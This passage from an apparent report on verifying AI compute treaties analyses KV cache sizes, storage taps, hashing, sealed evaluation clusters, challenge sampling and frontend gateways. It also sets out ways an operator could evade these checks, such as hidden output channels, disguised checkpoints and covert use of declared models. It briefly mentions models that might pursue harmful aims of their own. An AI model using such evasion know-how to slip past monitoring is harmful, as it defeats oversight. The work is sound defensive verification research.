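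2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 516 kilobytes.

The text of one token is about four bytes, so the cache is more than 100,000 times as large as the text.

DeepSeek-V3 doesn't store separate keys and values for each head. Each of its 61 layers stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct them, and 64 more numbers that carry the token's position. The formula becomes

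61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also merges neighbouring tokens. By the settings in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), about half the layers store one entry for every 4 tokens and the rest one for every 128. An entry takes 576 bytes, and the four-token layers add a 64-byte entry to a search index. With 30 layers of the four-token type and 31 of the other, the total is

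30 × 640 ÷ 4 + 31 × 576 ÷ 128 = about 4,900 bytes.

DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% of the size that a grouped-query model with 8 KV heads would need. With 61 layers, such a model would need 250 kilobytes per token, and 2% of that is 5 kilobytes, which agrees with the estimate.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model that goes further by letting many layers share the same entries. The whole model stores 2.5 entries per token, in 4-bit numbers. Each entry takes 356 bytes, including its part of the search index, so the total is 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token, which matches the figure DeepSeek reports.

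| Model | Cache per token | 64-token block | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 516 kB | 33 MB | 52 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 kB | 4.5 MB | 7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 4.9 kB | about 0.3 MB | about 0.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 kB | 0.06 MB | 0.09 GB |

The figures for the two newest models leave out a separate, uncompressed cache that covers only the most recent 128 tokens. An operator can save this cache for every token, at intervals, or never. Saving it for every token would take about eight times as much space as the compressed entries, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, so the same model could write about nine times as much to disk as it would if the cache were never saved.

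### How much traffic caches produce

Suppose a model with DeepSeek-V3's cache performs Wu and colleagues' average task and fetches the old context from shared disks on every turn. The servers would read about 2.3 gigabytes per turn, or 356 gigabytes over the 157 turns. The finished context of 56,000 tokens takes up 3.9 gigabytes, so they would read each stored byte about 90 times on average. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache, they would read 4.5 gigabytes over the whole task.

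Not all services reuse caches this heavily. In the usage data that Liu and colleagues collected in 2025, only about a fifth of users reused their stored tokens more than 1.5 times on average.

Heavy cache reuse makes the 6% average use assumed in the tap costs too low. A 32-server unit with one 400-gigabit storage port per server and a third of its servers running prefill could read caches at about 4.4 terabits per second, but the tap equipment costed earlier can hash only 3 terabits per second. If a system like DualPath filled all 32 ports, the rate would be 12.8 terabits per second. Hashing that would take 13 to 26 FPGAs instead of three to six, at a cost of $65,000 to $130,000, or 0.5 to 1.1% of the unit's price. That is still affordable, but a verifier should measure the traffic at a site with heavy agent use before ordering the equipment.

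A model load also becomes harder to spot by its volume. At 4.4 terabits per second, the unit reads 800 gigabytes every 1.5 seconds, so a verifier at such a site has to rely on hashes rather than sudden peaks in traffic. Smaller caches would ease both problems, but agents' contexts are growing, in some cases to a million tokens.

Wu and colleagues' traces came from reinforcement learning. While the agents attempt their tasks, the optimizer state and other data needed for training fill much of the servers' ordinary memory, which pushes the caches onto disks. Reinforcement learning on agents could therefore be much more visible on the storage fabric than its checkpoint writes alone would make it. Agents working for customers produce similar storage traffic, but customers' requests also have to cross the frontend. If servers read huge volumes of cache while few requests arrive from outside, the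 operator should have to explain what the agents were doing.

### Inferring a model's design from transfer sizes

If the frontend record shows that a customer sent a 100,000-token document, and the servers then wrote 7.03 gigabytes of cache, the model stores about 70.3 kilobytes per token. That fits DeepSeek-V3 and rules out Llama 3.1 405B with an ordinary 16-bit cache.

Exact block lengths narrow the possibilities further. A 64-token block from DeepSeek-V3 is 4,497,408 bytes long, which is divisible by 61, a prime that would be an odd choice for anything except the number of layers. Llama's block, at 33,030,144 bytes, is more ambiguous. It fits 126 layers with 8 KV heads, 63 layers with 16 KV heads, or 126 layers with 16 KV heads and 8-bit numbers. A verifier who has a list of declared models only has to check whether any of them fits the block length.

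Mooncake sends each layer's part of the cache as soon as prefill has finished with that layer, so a tap on the compute fabric might also be able to count the model's layers. But a connector for the vLLM inference program fetches the cache only after prefill ends, and DeepSeek's blocks on the storage fabric contain all the layers together.

Block lengths also depend on settings unrelated to the model. Inference programs divide the cache into pages of 16 to 64 kilobytes, which are too small to use a fast network efficiently. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which 64-kilobyte transfers reached 4 gigabytes per second and 16-megabyte transfers reached 49. LMCache therefore combines pages into larger chunks, whose size the operator chooses.

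Compression makes the inference much less reliable. *AnchorKV* (2026) reports shrinking the transfer from prefill to decode by a factor of 20. *SmartGen* (2026) sends only the entries the decode server needs, and mentions another method that stores each number in 2 bits. At 2 bits, Llama's cache would shrink to 64.5 kilobytes per token before adding scaling factors, close to DeepSeek-V3's 70.3. *OasisKV* (2026) aims to limit how much of the cache crosses the network, so that the transfer no longer grows in proportion to the text's length.

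Operators have good commercial reasons to use all of these methods, so an unexpected size is weak evidence of cheating unless the operator has declared its cache format. Even with a declared format, the verifier needs to see the cache contents to detect a fine-tune.

### Checking a computation from one slice

In a model's first layer, a token's key and value normally depend only on the token and its position, but in later layers they also depend on earlier tokens. A slice of cache from a deep layer, near the end of a long text, therefore depends on much of the preceding text and on the weights of all the layers below. nacicankaya estimates that a single slice can fingerprint the processing of tens of thousands of tokens.

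The verifier picks a recorded block and asks the operator for the text and the name of the model. The sealed cluster runs the declared model on the text, up to the layer the block came from, and compares the result with the block. It can process the text in large batches, even if the original server generated part of it one token at a time. nacicankaya quotes DeepSeek's prefill figure of 73,700 tokens per second on one server. That figure includes tokens already in the cache, so a fresh run would be slower, but checking a 30,000-token context should still take little compute.

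A match ties a model to a text and a time, which a record of weight loads can't do. Checking for a match could also expose an undeclared adapter, because the adapter would change the keys and values in the layers above it. A captured slice is usable only if the operator says which job, layer and token positions it came from. nacicankaya suggests attaching these labels to each transfer, since they are tiny compared with the data.

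Some newer designs weaken the check. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, but apart from one conversion step, the cache it keeps on disk comes only from the output of the first 20. An operator could fine-tune the upper 20 layers without changing the cache the model produces for a given text. The verifier would also have to test whether the declared model would plausibly have produced the answer.

In the same model, each token draws on at most 512 selected entries per layer, plus the 128 most recent tokens. Changing an early sentence might therefore have little effect on a particular slice much later in the text. Challenging several positions would help, but somebody needs to measure how sensitive the slices are to such changes before a treaty relies on them.

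### Keeping the text and repeating the arithmetic

An operator cannot keep every cache for months. The 32-server unit in nacicankaya's example writes 385,000 tokens per second. That is about 133 gigabytes a day as text, but about 2,300 terabytes a day as DeepSeek-V3 cache, which would fill €42,000 worth of disks at the price used earlier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives a guaranteed lifetime of only 72 hours for stored caches. To answer a later challenge, the operator would have to regenerate the cache from the saved text, bit for bit.

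Ordinary inference software does not guarantee this. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and the software often changes the order of its additions to suit the batch size.

This problem looks more solvable than it did in April, when nacicankaya called exact re-execution "more speculative". *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that produces the same bits for a token regardless of its position in a batch. DeepSeek built it for debugging and consistent training, and reports that it reduces speed only slightly. A verifier could ask other operators to use software with the same property. However, Cankaya and colleagues leave exact re-execution outside the scope of their design, and it remains untested as a treaty tool.

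When DeepSeek's next model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resumes from a stored cache, it may rebuild the missing recent-token part only approximately, by reprocessing the last 128 tokens. The cache values for the new text then depend on where the stored part ended, so running the whole conversation in one pass would give slightly different numbers, and the hash would not match. To repeat the computation exactly, the operator has to log each point where the server resumed and whether it rebuilt the recent-token part, which would take very little space.

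Small caches can also make hashes harder to reproduce when each hash covers several blocks. At one hash per megabyte, each hash covers about 17 blocks from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If a decode server writes blocks for many customers in turn, the operator may need the text of 17 conversations to reproduce one hash. Starting a new hash with each block would avoid this, but it would require a more complicated tap and many more hashes.

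nacicankaya suggests that if exact repetition fails, the taps store a few randomly chosen slices in full, so that the sealed cluster could accept small differences. The parties would have to set the tolerance above the rounding noise and below the changes that a light fine-tune makes, and with 4-bit caches there may be little room between the two.

### What the check costs in privacy

Anyone who has both the model's weights and an ordinary, uncompressed cache can recover the text. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If a model with a vocabulary of that size has an ordinary first-layer cache, an attacker could compute the first-layer key for every token and find the match. An attacker who has only a deeper layer's cache could guess the text one token at a time, testing each candidate against the next entry. A tap that stores slices in full is therefore storing customers'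 conversations in another form and needs the same protection as the sealed cluster.

Hashes reveal much less. If the same blocks produce the same hashes on every read, the verifier can still follow a conversation from turn to turn, see how long it grows, and see when two servers use the same document. With exact arithmetic and an open-weight model, the verifier could also run the model on a document it suspects a customer of using and look for the resulting hashes in the record. The operator can prevent this by encrypting the stored blocks with secret keys given only to the sealed cluster.

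Keeping the text is harder to reconcile with privacy. As nacicankaya notes, most privacy-focused inference services protect their customers by keeping no logs and erasing data immediately. A service that erases the text cannot answer a challenge about its cache a month later. It would have to either store conversations in a form that only the sealed cluster can read, or agree with the verifier on challenges within hours, before it deletes anything.

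## Comparing the record with the declarations

At the end of a day the verifier has a long list of hashes, each with a time and a cable, and the operator has the data behind them. Checking them against the declaration takes four steps:

1. The verifier works out from the declaration what each server should have read and written, and when.
2. It subtracts the traffic that the operator's manifest explains.
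3. It challenges whatever is left over, plus a random sample of the explained traffic, because an explanation can be false.
4. The operator feeds the challenged data into a closed evaluation environment (the sealed cluster of earlier sections), which reports whether the data fits the hashes and the explanation.

The verifier can do the arithmetic for every transfer because it takes little compute. Opening the data is slower and needs more precautions, so the verifier might open only a few thousand pieces a day.

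### What the operator has to declare

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a ledger that could serve as a starting point. Dean and Larsen designed it to show how much of a company's computing goes into making models more capable, so it tracks chip time rather than files. Each entry covers one workload and gives its user, chip type, time window and GPU-hours. Inference entries also give the model and the number of tokens. Research entries list code and datasets, and point to any other jobs the work started. One example entry is for a research job that used 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, a script called train.py and a dataset called web-mix-v9.

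A verifier could not predict that job's storage traffic from the entry. Suppose the job trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 4,000 chips for a day. If it saved 14 terabytes every 40 minutes, the taps should have recorded 36 saves, or 504 terabytes. If it used the compact 8-byte format and saved 8 terabytes every two hours, they should have recorded 12 saves, or 96 terabytes. The declaration therefore has to state details such as the save format and how often the job saves.

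| The verifier needs to know | In Dean and Larsen's ledger | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with registered hashes and exact file lengths | Model name, except for research jobs | What the servers should read |
| Storage format, including bytes per parameter | No | Size of each load or save |
| Placement: servers, number of copies, loading method | Chip type only | Which cables carry the data, and how often |
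| Start times and save intervals | Time window | When the traffic should appear |
| Caches, backups and spare servers | No, apart from a company-wide estimate of idle chips | Traffic that is neither a load nor a save |

No operator can foresee every crash, so it would declare its plans in advance and log restarts and changes as they happen.

The comparison also has to be made file by file. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error in a company's compute accounts to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to show whether a company had halved its research, but a 6% error in a day's weight loads could hide a whole model.

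### The manifest and the challenge

The manifest links the recorded hashes to files and jobs, some of which share a hash. In a frontend example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets, and the operator sends an answer of 120 packets followed by one of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If the operator has not recorded which packets the hash covers, it cannot rebuild the data when the verifier challenges that hash.

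*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the operator can keep two manifests. The public manifest gives the verifier broad labels, such as "file download", for each range of hashes. The private one adds the details that the evaluation environment needs. The labels help the verifier choose what to challenge, but they are only the operator's claims.

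The operator must fix the manifest before it learns which hashes the verifier will challenge. Otherwise it could invent an explanation to suit each challenge. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) includes this rule in a related design for training runs. An auditor signs the end of the record before anyone reveals the random number that selects the samples.

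### Inside the evaluation environment

The operator and the verifier do not trust each other's computers, so the *System overview* proposes at least three small clusters inside the operator's building. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The clusters use different hardware and software, receive the same inputs through split fibres, and release a result only if all of them produce it. The verifier's challenges enter over a one-way link. If the checks find nothing wrong, the output might be only the list of challenged hashes.

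CIVET, a precedent from arms control, analyses radiation readings from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. But a radiation reading is tiny compared with a model, and software that can take apart terabyte files gives an attacker many more places to hide something. The *System overview* points out that even a leak of a few bits could matter, because the verifier's own programmable machines handle the weights. The environment could be as small as three racks, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

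Most storage challenges need only the hash and registry checks described earlier. Re-execution is necessary when the verifier wants to know how the data was produced, because a checkpoint can match its hashes and still come from a different training run than the one declared. To test this, the environment starts from the previous checkpoint, repeats the declared training steps and compares the results with the checkpoint being verified.

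Repeating part of a training run to check it can take a lot of computing. Suppose a run on 16,384 accelerators sends a checkpoint to storage every 40 minutes. Repeating one interval on 256 similar accelerators would take 64 times as long, or about 43 hours. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would shorten the job by keeping the weights from every recent step, so that a check has to repeat only one step. For a model with 405 billion parameters, each copy takes 810 gigabytes, and 100 steps take 81 terabytes. This works for challenges during the run. To answer a challenge months later, the operator would need to have kept every copy or be able to replay the run from a saved checkpoint.

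Re-execution also has to reproduce the rounding of the original calculation. The *System overview* lists what the operator must record for inference: the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work between chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and it can be logged as a single number. Training is harder to reproduce exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. When a run splits single layers between chips, the available settings for exact repeatability reduce the bandwidth between those chips by 64 to 89%. The paper proposes new software to avoid this loss.

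A verifier could accept small differences instead, but a cheater can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that approximate checking leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token of output. At that rate, a site with 200,000 accelerators running at full capacity could smuggle out a 1-terabyte model through its ordinary answers in under three days.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative

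A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, even to a sealed cluster. The operator computes the proof, and the verifier can check it anywhere. The *System overview* keeps this as a fallback because the proofs still take a lot of computation. It cites zkLLM, which needs 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

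Proving only a sample of requests keeps the amount of hardware needed small. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. Those 100 chips would be 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000. By the same source's extrapolation, a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs.

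Proofs of training are further off. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that existing systems convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic, and so prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. They propose a design that would prove the actual calculation, and expect a deployable proof of concept within about three years. The design does not yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which rules out much of today's frontier training. It also needs network taps, because without outside evidence an operator could prove a consistent record of a run that never happened.

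Re-execution in a closed environment is therefore the better choice for the next few years. Weight loads might still be a good early use for proofs, because the operator can show that a recorded megabyte belongs to a registered file with a proof about hashes rather than about a run of the model.

### How many challenges are enough

Suppose a fraction *p* of the records is false. A random challenge misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent challenges all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The verifier therefore finds at least one false record with probability

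1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 challenges, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching the operator. The chance that every challenge misses the false records is 0.999^3,200, or 4%. The *System overview* gives more values.

| Challenges | Chance of finding 1% false records | Chance of finding 0.1% | Share of false records ruled out if all pass (95% confidence) |
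|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% | above 0.10% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | over 99.9% | above 0.03% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a large site needs no more challenges than a small one. But the result holds only if the operator cannot predict which records the verifier will challenge, and if a false record always fails when challenged. If the check detects only half of the false records, 3,200 challenges give an 80% chance instead of 96%.

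An allowance of 0.1% is also generous for storage traffic. At the 6% average use that nacicankaya assumes, a unit of 32 servers moves about 16,600 terabytes a day. 0.1% of that is 16.6 terabytes, enough to load a 1-terabyte model 16 times.

Uniform sampling would almost certainly miss a single load. The unit moves about 500,000 terabytes in a month, so one hidden terabyte is two-millionths of the record. With 3,200 challenges spread evenly over the month, the verifier has a 0.6% chance of hitting it. The verifier would need about 1.5 million challenges for a 95% chance.

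Listing every large read and challenging each one works much better than uniform sampling. If the unit runs 16 copies of a model and each restarts once a day, the month's list has 480 loads plus the hidden one. Challenging one piece of every load is certain to test the hidden model. If that model shares 90% of its data with the declared one, a single piece has a 10% chance of exposing it, but 29 pieces per load raise the chance to 95%. This takes about 14,000 challenges a month, roughly 1% of what uniform sampling would need.

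The verifier should build this list from the sizes and times the taps recorded, not from the labels in the manifest, which the operator writes. It should also keep sampling the small transfers at random, or the operator would learn that they go unchecked.

### One day at a site that declares only inference

Suppose a site runs 40 copies of a 1-terabyte model with 500 billion parameters, each copy on two servers. The operator declares only inference and says that all caches stay inside the servers. One morning it installs a new version of the model, so all 80 servers restart and each reads the whole file. The verifier expects 80 terabytes of weight reads and almost no writes. The taps record 83 terabytes of reads and, in the afternoon, a burst of parallel writes totaling 14 terabytes.

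| What the taps recorded | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 reads about 4% too long | The tap counts packet headers | Every load carries extra data | Send a file of known length past the tap |
| Three extra reads of exactly 1 TB | Servers failed and reloaded the model | A fine-tuned copy of the same size | Compare their hashes with those of the declared reads |
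| Two extra reads of 1.5 TB | Staff forgot to declare a test of the next model | Somebody is running a hidden model | Look up the tensors in the registry, then trace what the servers did with the model |
| 14 TB of writes | Servers saved their caches before maintenance | A training checkpoint | Re-run the declared model on the text behind a few pieces |
| 14 TB of writes | Servers saved their memory after a crash | A training checkpoint | Look for the declared weights in the saved memory |

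The verifier can narrow down the cause of the extra 3 terabytes before it opens any data. A standard packet carries about 1,460 bytes of file data and 58 bytes of headers and other overhead. A tap that counted both would record 80 terabytes of file data as 83.2, and every read would appear too long by the same proportion.

Three extra full-length reads suggest restarts. The Llama 3 failure rate given earlier is about one per 50,000 GPU-hours, so the site's 640 accelerators would have a failure about every three days. One failed copy would explain two of the reads, and a replacement server that had to start twice could explain the third. Three separate failures in one day are much less likely and would happen on about 0.4% of days. If the hashes start at fixed positions in the file, the verifier can compare the extra reads with the declared ones without a challenge. Otherwise, it challenges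 a few dozen pieces from each read.

The writes are more serious. Fourteen terabytes is the usual size of a full checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters, twice as many as the declared model has. It is also a plausible amount of cache. At DeepSeek-V3's 70 kilobytes per token, 14 terabytes would hold the cache for 200 million tokens, which 80 busy servers produce in three and a half minutes by nacicankaya's estimate of output speed. A single burst fits better with servers emptying their caches before maintenance, at about 175 gigabytes each, than with somebody switching on cache storage by mistake, because then the writes would have continued all afternoon.

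The verifier can search the record of earlier days for bursts of the same size, because a training run normally saves many checkpoints. Finding none would not clear the operator, who could have kept the earlier checkpoints inside the servers and sent out only the last. A later read of 2 terabytes, the size of the finished weights alone, would add to suspicion.

Only the burst's content can show whether the operator declared it correctly. Suppose the operator declares the burst as cache, and the verifier challenges 20 random pieces. If the whole burst is a checkpoint, any one piece will reveal that. If the operator has mixed 2 terabytes of hidden weights into 12 terabytes of real cache, the 20 pieces still have a 95% chance of including some of the weights.

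An unencrypted checkpoint is also easy to recognise if the operator declares it as something else, such as a cache. The Adam optimizer keeps two averages, and one is an average of squares, so it has no negative values, whereas about half of a model's weights are negative. The 16-bit weights are rounded versions of the higher-precision weights in the same file. Encryption would hide both patterns, but the operator would then have to supply the key to show that the data was a cache.

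### What different failures mean

The *System overview* says the operator has failed the challenge if data is missing or a hash is wrong, and it calls for an investigation if a result cannot be reproduced. The causes differ enough that they should be treated separately.

**Missing data.** Disks fail, so an honest operator can lose a file. But if the verifier accepted disk failure as an excuse, a cheater would delete the evidence. A second copy of the 14-terabyte burst would cost about €250 at the disk price used earlier, so it is reasonable to make the operator responsible for any loss.

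If a hash does not match, the data the operator produced is not exactly the data that crossed the cable. If the manifest has the wrong starting point, the neighbouring hashes fail too, and moving the boundary fixes them all. A single flipped bit spoils only one hash, and the environment can test that explanation by flipping each bit in turn. A megabyte contains 8 million bits, so the test means hashing 8 terabytes, which one of the tap's hashing chips could do in under three minutes. If no flip gives the recorded hash, the mismatch did not come from a single-bit error, such as one caused by a cosmic ray. The operator checks the tap's hashes as they come out, so it would also find it hard to blame the tap months later.

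Sometimes the data is authentic, but rerunning the declared calculation does not reproduce the recorded result. The operator may have logged the wrong settings, the equipment may have a fault, or the servers may have done something else. The environment can try other plausible batch sizes and software versions. If one of them reproduces the recorded bits exactly, the log was probably wrong. If none does, the verifier still does not know whether it has found a software bug or a hidden fine-tune.

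The clusters in the environment may also produce conflicting results. In that case they release none, and the investigation has to start with the clusters rather than the operator.

Even very rare faults produce regular false alarms. If one honest record in 100,000 fails, a site that answers 3,200 challenges a day will have about one false alarm a month. A thousand such sites would have 32 a day.

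### Attributing a mismatch

The verifier cannot tell from a mismatch whether it came from cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, which the *System overview* calls the attribution problem. The agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation, but the checks will deter nobody if the operator can dismiss every alarm as a fault. In an earlier example, each load of an undeclared model carried a 5% risk of exposure, which gives a 95% risk over 60 loads. If the operator can dismiss four out of five alarms as faults, the risk falls to 1% per load and 45% over 60 loads.

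The *System overview* recommends testing the system before deployment to learn which false alarms are typical. The parties would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more information, to determine whether a discrepancy came from error or malice. The overview does not specify these steps. They might start with repeating the check and taking a wider sample from the same servers and hours, then move on to examining logs and disks and interviewing staff.

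Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the discrepancies that their auditor could not resolve, together with an estimated error rate. Under a treaty, it would also help if the parties kept a shared list of these discrepancies for every site. Apart from the occasional broken machine, most accidental faults should be spread across the site roughly in proportion to traffic. If failures keep returning to the same few servers after technicians have replaced the parts, an accidental fault becomes a less likely explanation.

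*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar problem that nuclear negotiators faced in 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a ban on all tests required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, rather than the science. Inspections also gave the other side a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

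Daley therefore wants the parties to an AI agreement to decide in advance what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. Unlike the negotiators of 1963, they could allow thousands of challenges a day, because a challenge inside a closed environment reveals very little if the environment works. They would still have to bargain over how often inspectors may go further and read logs or remove disks.

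## Why extra use of a declared model leaves no storage trace

The checks described so far start from data that crossed the storage fabric, so they cannot expose hidden extra work by a declared model, as nacicankaya concedes in the footnote quoted earlier. An appendix to the same note lists what an operator must do to run a secret job: get instructions to the accelerators, run the job without leaving a detectable trace on the internal networks, and get the results out. If the job needs a model the verifier doesn't know, the operator must also get its weights past the storage taps, a step that using a declared model avoids.

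### From premises to conclusion

The note does not spell out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Servers read the weights from storage when a copy of the model starts, and then keep them in accelerator memory.
2. Every later request uses the weights in memory, so it needs no new read.
3. The amount of weight data read therefore depends on the size of the model and how often servers load it, regardless of how many tokens it writes.
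4. An undeclared model is not in memory yet. Its weights have to reach the accelerators from somewhere before it can write a single token.

Operators keep a model's weights in memory because the model needs them at each step of generating text, and fetching them from storage every time would make the service more than 100 times slower. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one step takes about 30 milliseconds. Two servers need 4 seconds to fetch an 800-gigabyte model through their eight storage ports.

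In the example at the start, an operator with 4,096 accelerators declared five trillion tokens for October but generated eight trillion. If the model takes up 1 terabyte and each copy runs on 16 accelerators, the site has 256 copies. Starting each copy once takes 256 terabytes of reads, provided every accelerator fetches only its own shard. The taps would record the same 256 terabytes whether the site then generated five trillion tokens, eight trillion or none. At the output speed that nacicankaya estimates, the site could have generated 16.5 trillion tokens in the month, so the declared work would have used 30% of its capacity and the actual work used 48%.

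Extra use of a declared model can continue all month without moving any weights, because they are already loaded. To use an undeclared model for even one question, the operator must first move at least its weights, though possibly by a route that the taps do not cover.

### One thousandth of a large cluster

The same appendix considers a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that writes about 100 million tokens per second. If the operator hides 0.1% of this output, that is 100,000 tokens per second, or

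100,000 × 86,400 = 8.64 billion tokens a day.

About 100 accelerators could do this work. The agent tasks that Wu and colleagues recorded added about 67,000 tokens each, so the hidden share would cover well over 100,000 such tasks a day without adding any weight traffic. An undeclared 1-terabyte model would need about seven copies to do the same work, and the taps would record between 1 and 7 terabytes of traffic that matched nothing in the registry.

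The 0.1% threshold is arbitrary, as nacicankaya admits. The speed is also uncertain. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens per second for each accelerator, which is twice as fast and would double the hidden output.

Whether extra use of a declared model matters depends on the model. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification*, whose author warns that it probably contains major errors, argues that a large amount of inference on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, is not dangerous. It makes exceptions for cases where the owner uses the output to train a much stronger model, or where the model is already dangerous because people can use it for cyberattacks or because it would pursue harmful aims of its own if it had enough influence. An agreement on frontier AI would mostly concern models far stronger than Llama 3.3 70B, so the exceptions are likely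 to apply in most cases.

### Traces that do grow with use

At a real site, however, storage traffic does rise when a model is used more, because servers store more KV caches, the operator starts more copies of the model, and log files grow. The 8.64 billion hidden tokens could add a lot of this traffic or none.

| Possible trace | Data per day | When the trace is absent |
|---|---|---|
| KV caches on shared disks | 607 TB with DeepSeek-V3's cache, 7.7 TB with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's | Servers keep the caches in their own memory, or discard them |
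| Loads of additional copies | Up to 7 TB, on the day they start | Existing copies have spare capacity |
| Logs | 35 GB as plain text, 2.2 TB with web formatting | The service does not log these requests |

Stored caches are the best evidence of these. A genuine block of cache shows that some server processed the tokens in it, so the verifier can count distinct blocks to find a minimum number of tokens processed. But a server can keep the cache in accelerator memory while the model generates its answer, then discard the cache without storing it. nacicankaya describes cache loads from storage as "localized and occasional". If the parties monitor the boundary of a pod of a few hundred accelerators, as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests for inference, caches that move within the pod do not cross a tap.

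Long agent tasks are harder to run without stored caches. If the servers in Wu and colleagues' traces had kept no caches between turns, they would have processed about 5.1 million tokens per task instead of 67,000. That is a strong reason to store caches somewhere, though the servers' own memory may be large enough to hold them for a small number of hidden tasks.

Loading additional copies is weaker evidence of use. A month with many loads was probably a busy one, and if the operator has declared that it adds a copy only when the existing ones are 80% busy, a new load implies a minimum level of use. But a copy on 16 accelerators can generate about 2 billion tokens a day, and the taps record the same single load whether it generates that many or sits idle. In the October example, all three trillion extra tokens fit within the spare capacity of copies that were already running.

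A model doesn't need a log to answer a request. An agreement could require operators to log everything, but an operator hiding a job probably wouldn't log it.

Storage traffic can show the minimum amount a declared model was used, but never the maximum. The minimum can still disprove a declaration. If the operator declares five trillion tokens and the verifier finds distinct cache blocks for six trillion, the declaration is false.

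A hidden job also needs input. A model that looks for weaknesses in foreign software has to be given the software, and if that comes from shared disks, the taps record the read. The read would be easy to overlook, however. At 6% average use, the storage networks of a 100,000-accelerator cluster move about 6.5 million terabytes a day, while the text of the hidden output comes to 35 gigabytes. The input and results can also travel over the frontend network, as part of the requests and answers.

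### Recording what goes in and comes out

Taps on the frontend cover what storage taps miss. If the people who want the results are outside the building, their instructions have to go in and the results have to come out. The verifier can't predict what customers will ask, but it can rerun the declared work to check whether what leaves the site follows from the requests that came in and the declared state of the cluster. This check requires guards and inspections to ensure that the tapped links are the only way in or out.

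In the October example, simply counting outgoing bytes might be enough. At 250 bytes per token, five trillion tokens make 1,250 terabytes of outgoing traffic and eight trillion make 2,000. The operator could narrow the gap by packing more tokens into each message, so it would be safer to challenge random pieces of the traffic and count their tokens in the sealed cluster. Three-eighths of the answers went to the undeclared user, so ten random challenges have a 99% chance of including at least one of those answers.

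Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device, the active tap described earlier, for this boundary. It sits just inside the point where the site decrypts traffic from outside. The random numbers that it writes into packet headers come from a coin-flip protocol:

1. The operator's device and the verifier's device each choose a number and commit to it.
2. Both reveal their numbers.
3. The gateway combines the two, so neither party can control the result.

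The devices do this in bulk before the packets arrive, so it causes no delay. Because the gateway changes port numbers, it also keeps tables of open connections so it can return each reply to the right place.

Storing a year of outgoing traffic is affordable even with wasteful formatting. At 2,000 tokens per second each, 100,000 accelerators would produce 1.26 million terabytes of it. The disks would cost the operator about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a site.

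The *System overview* describes a way to re-run challenged requests on ordinary accelerators without trusting them. A small trusted device sends an accelerator the request without the recorded answer, then compares the accelerator's answer with the recorded one. An accelerator that doesn't know the recorded answer can match it only by doing the calculation.

*Sable* (2026), a system for proving that a language model produced a particular output, is a possible alternative. Its verifier compares the weights with the registered ones before doing any heavy computation, so a proof made with different weights fails early. However, a proof or a re-run covers only an answer that the operator has presented. It cannot show that the model gave no others, so the verifier also needs the gateway's complete record.

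The gateway limits what can leave the site, but it does not stop a hidden job from running or limit hidden messages coming in. To get 0.1% of the cluster's output, or 100,000 tokens per second, past the gateway, a cheater would need a hidden channel of 1.6 to 3.2 megabits per second. nacicankaya estimates that strict formatting rules could reduce the channel's capacity to about 100 bits per second, enough for six tokens per second, but calls these numbers "informed guesses at best" because public data on this traffic is scarce. The main open problem is that re-running a model does not always reproduce its output exactly. Until it does, a cheater may have considerably more capacity.

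### Approved models and forbidden uses

Re-running a request can confirm which model answered it, but not whether the agreement allowed the request. The *System overview* describes covert use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to catch, and argues that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and covert training.

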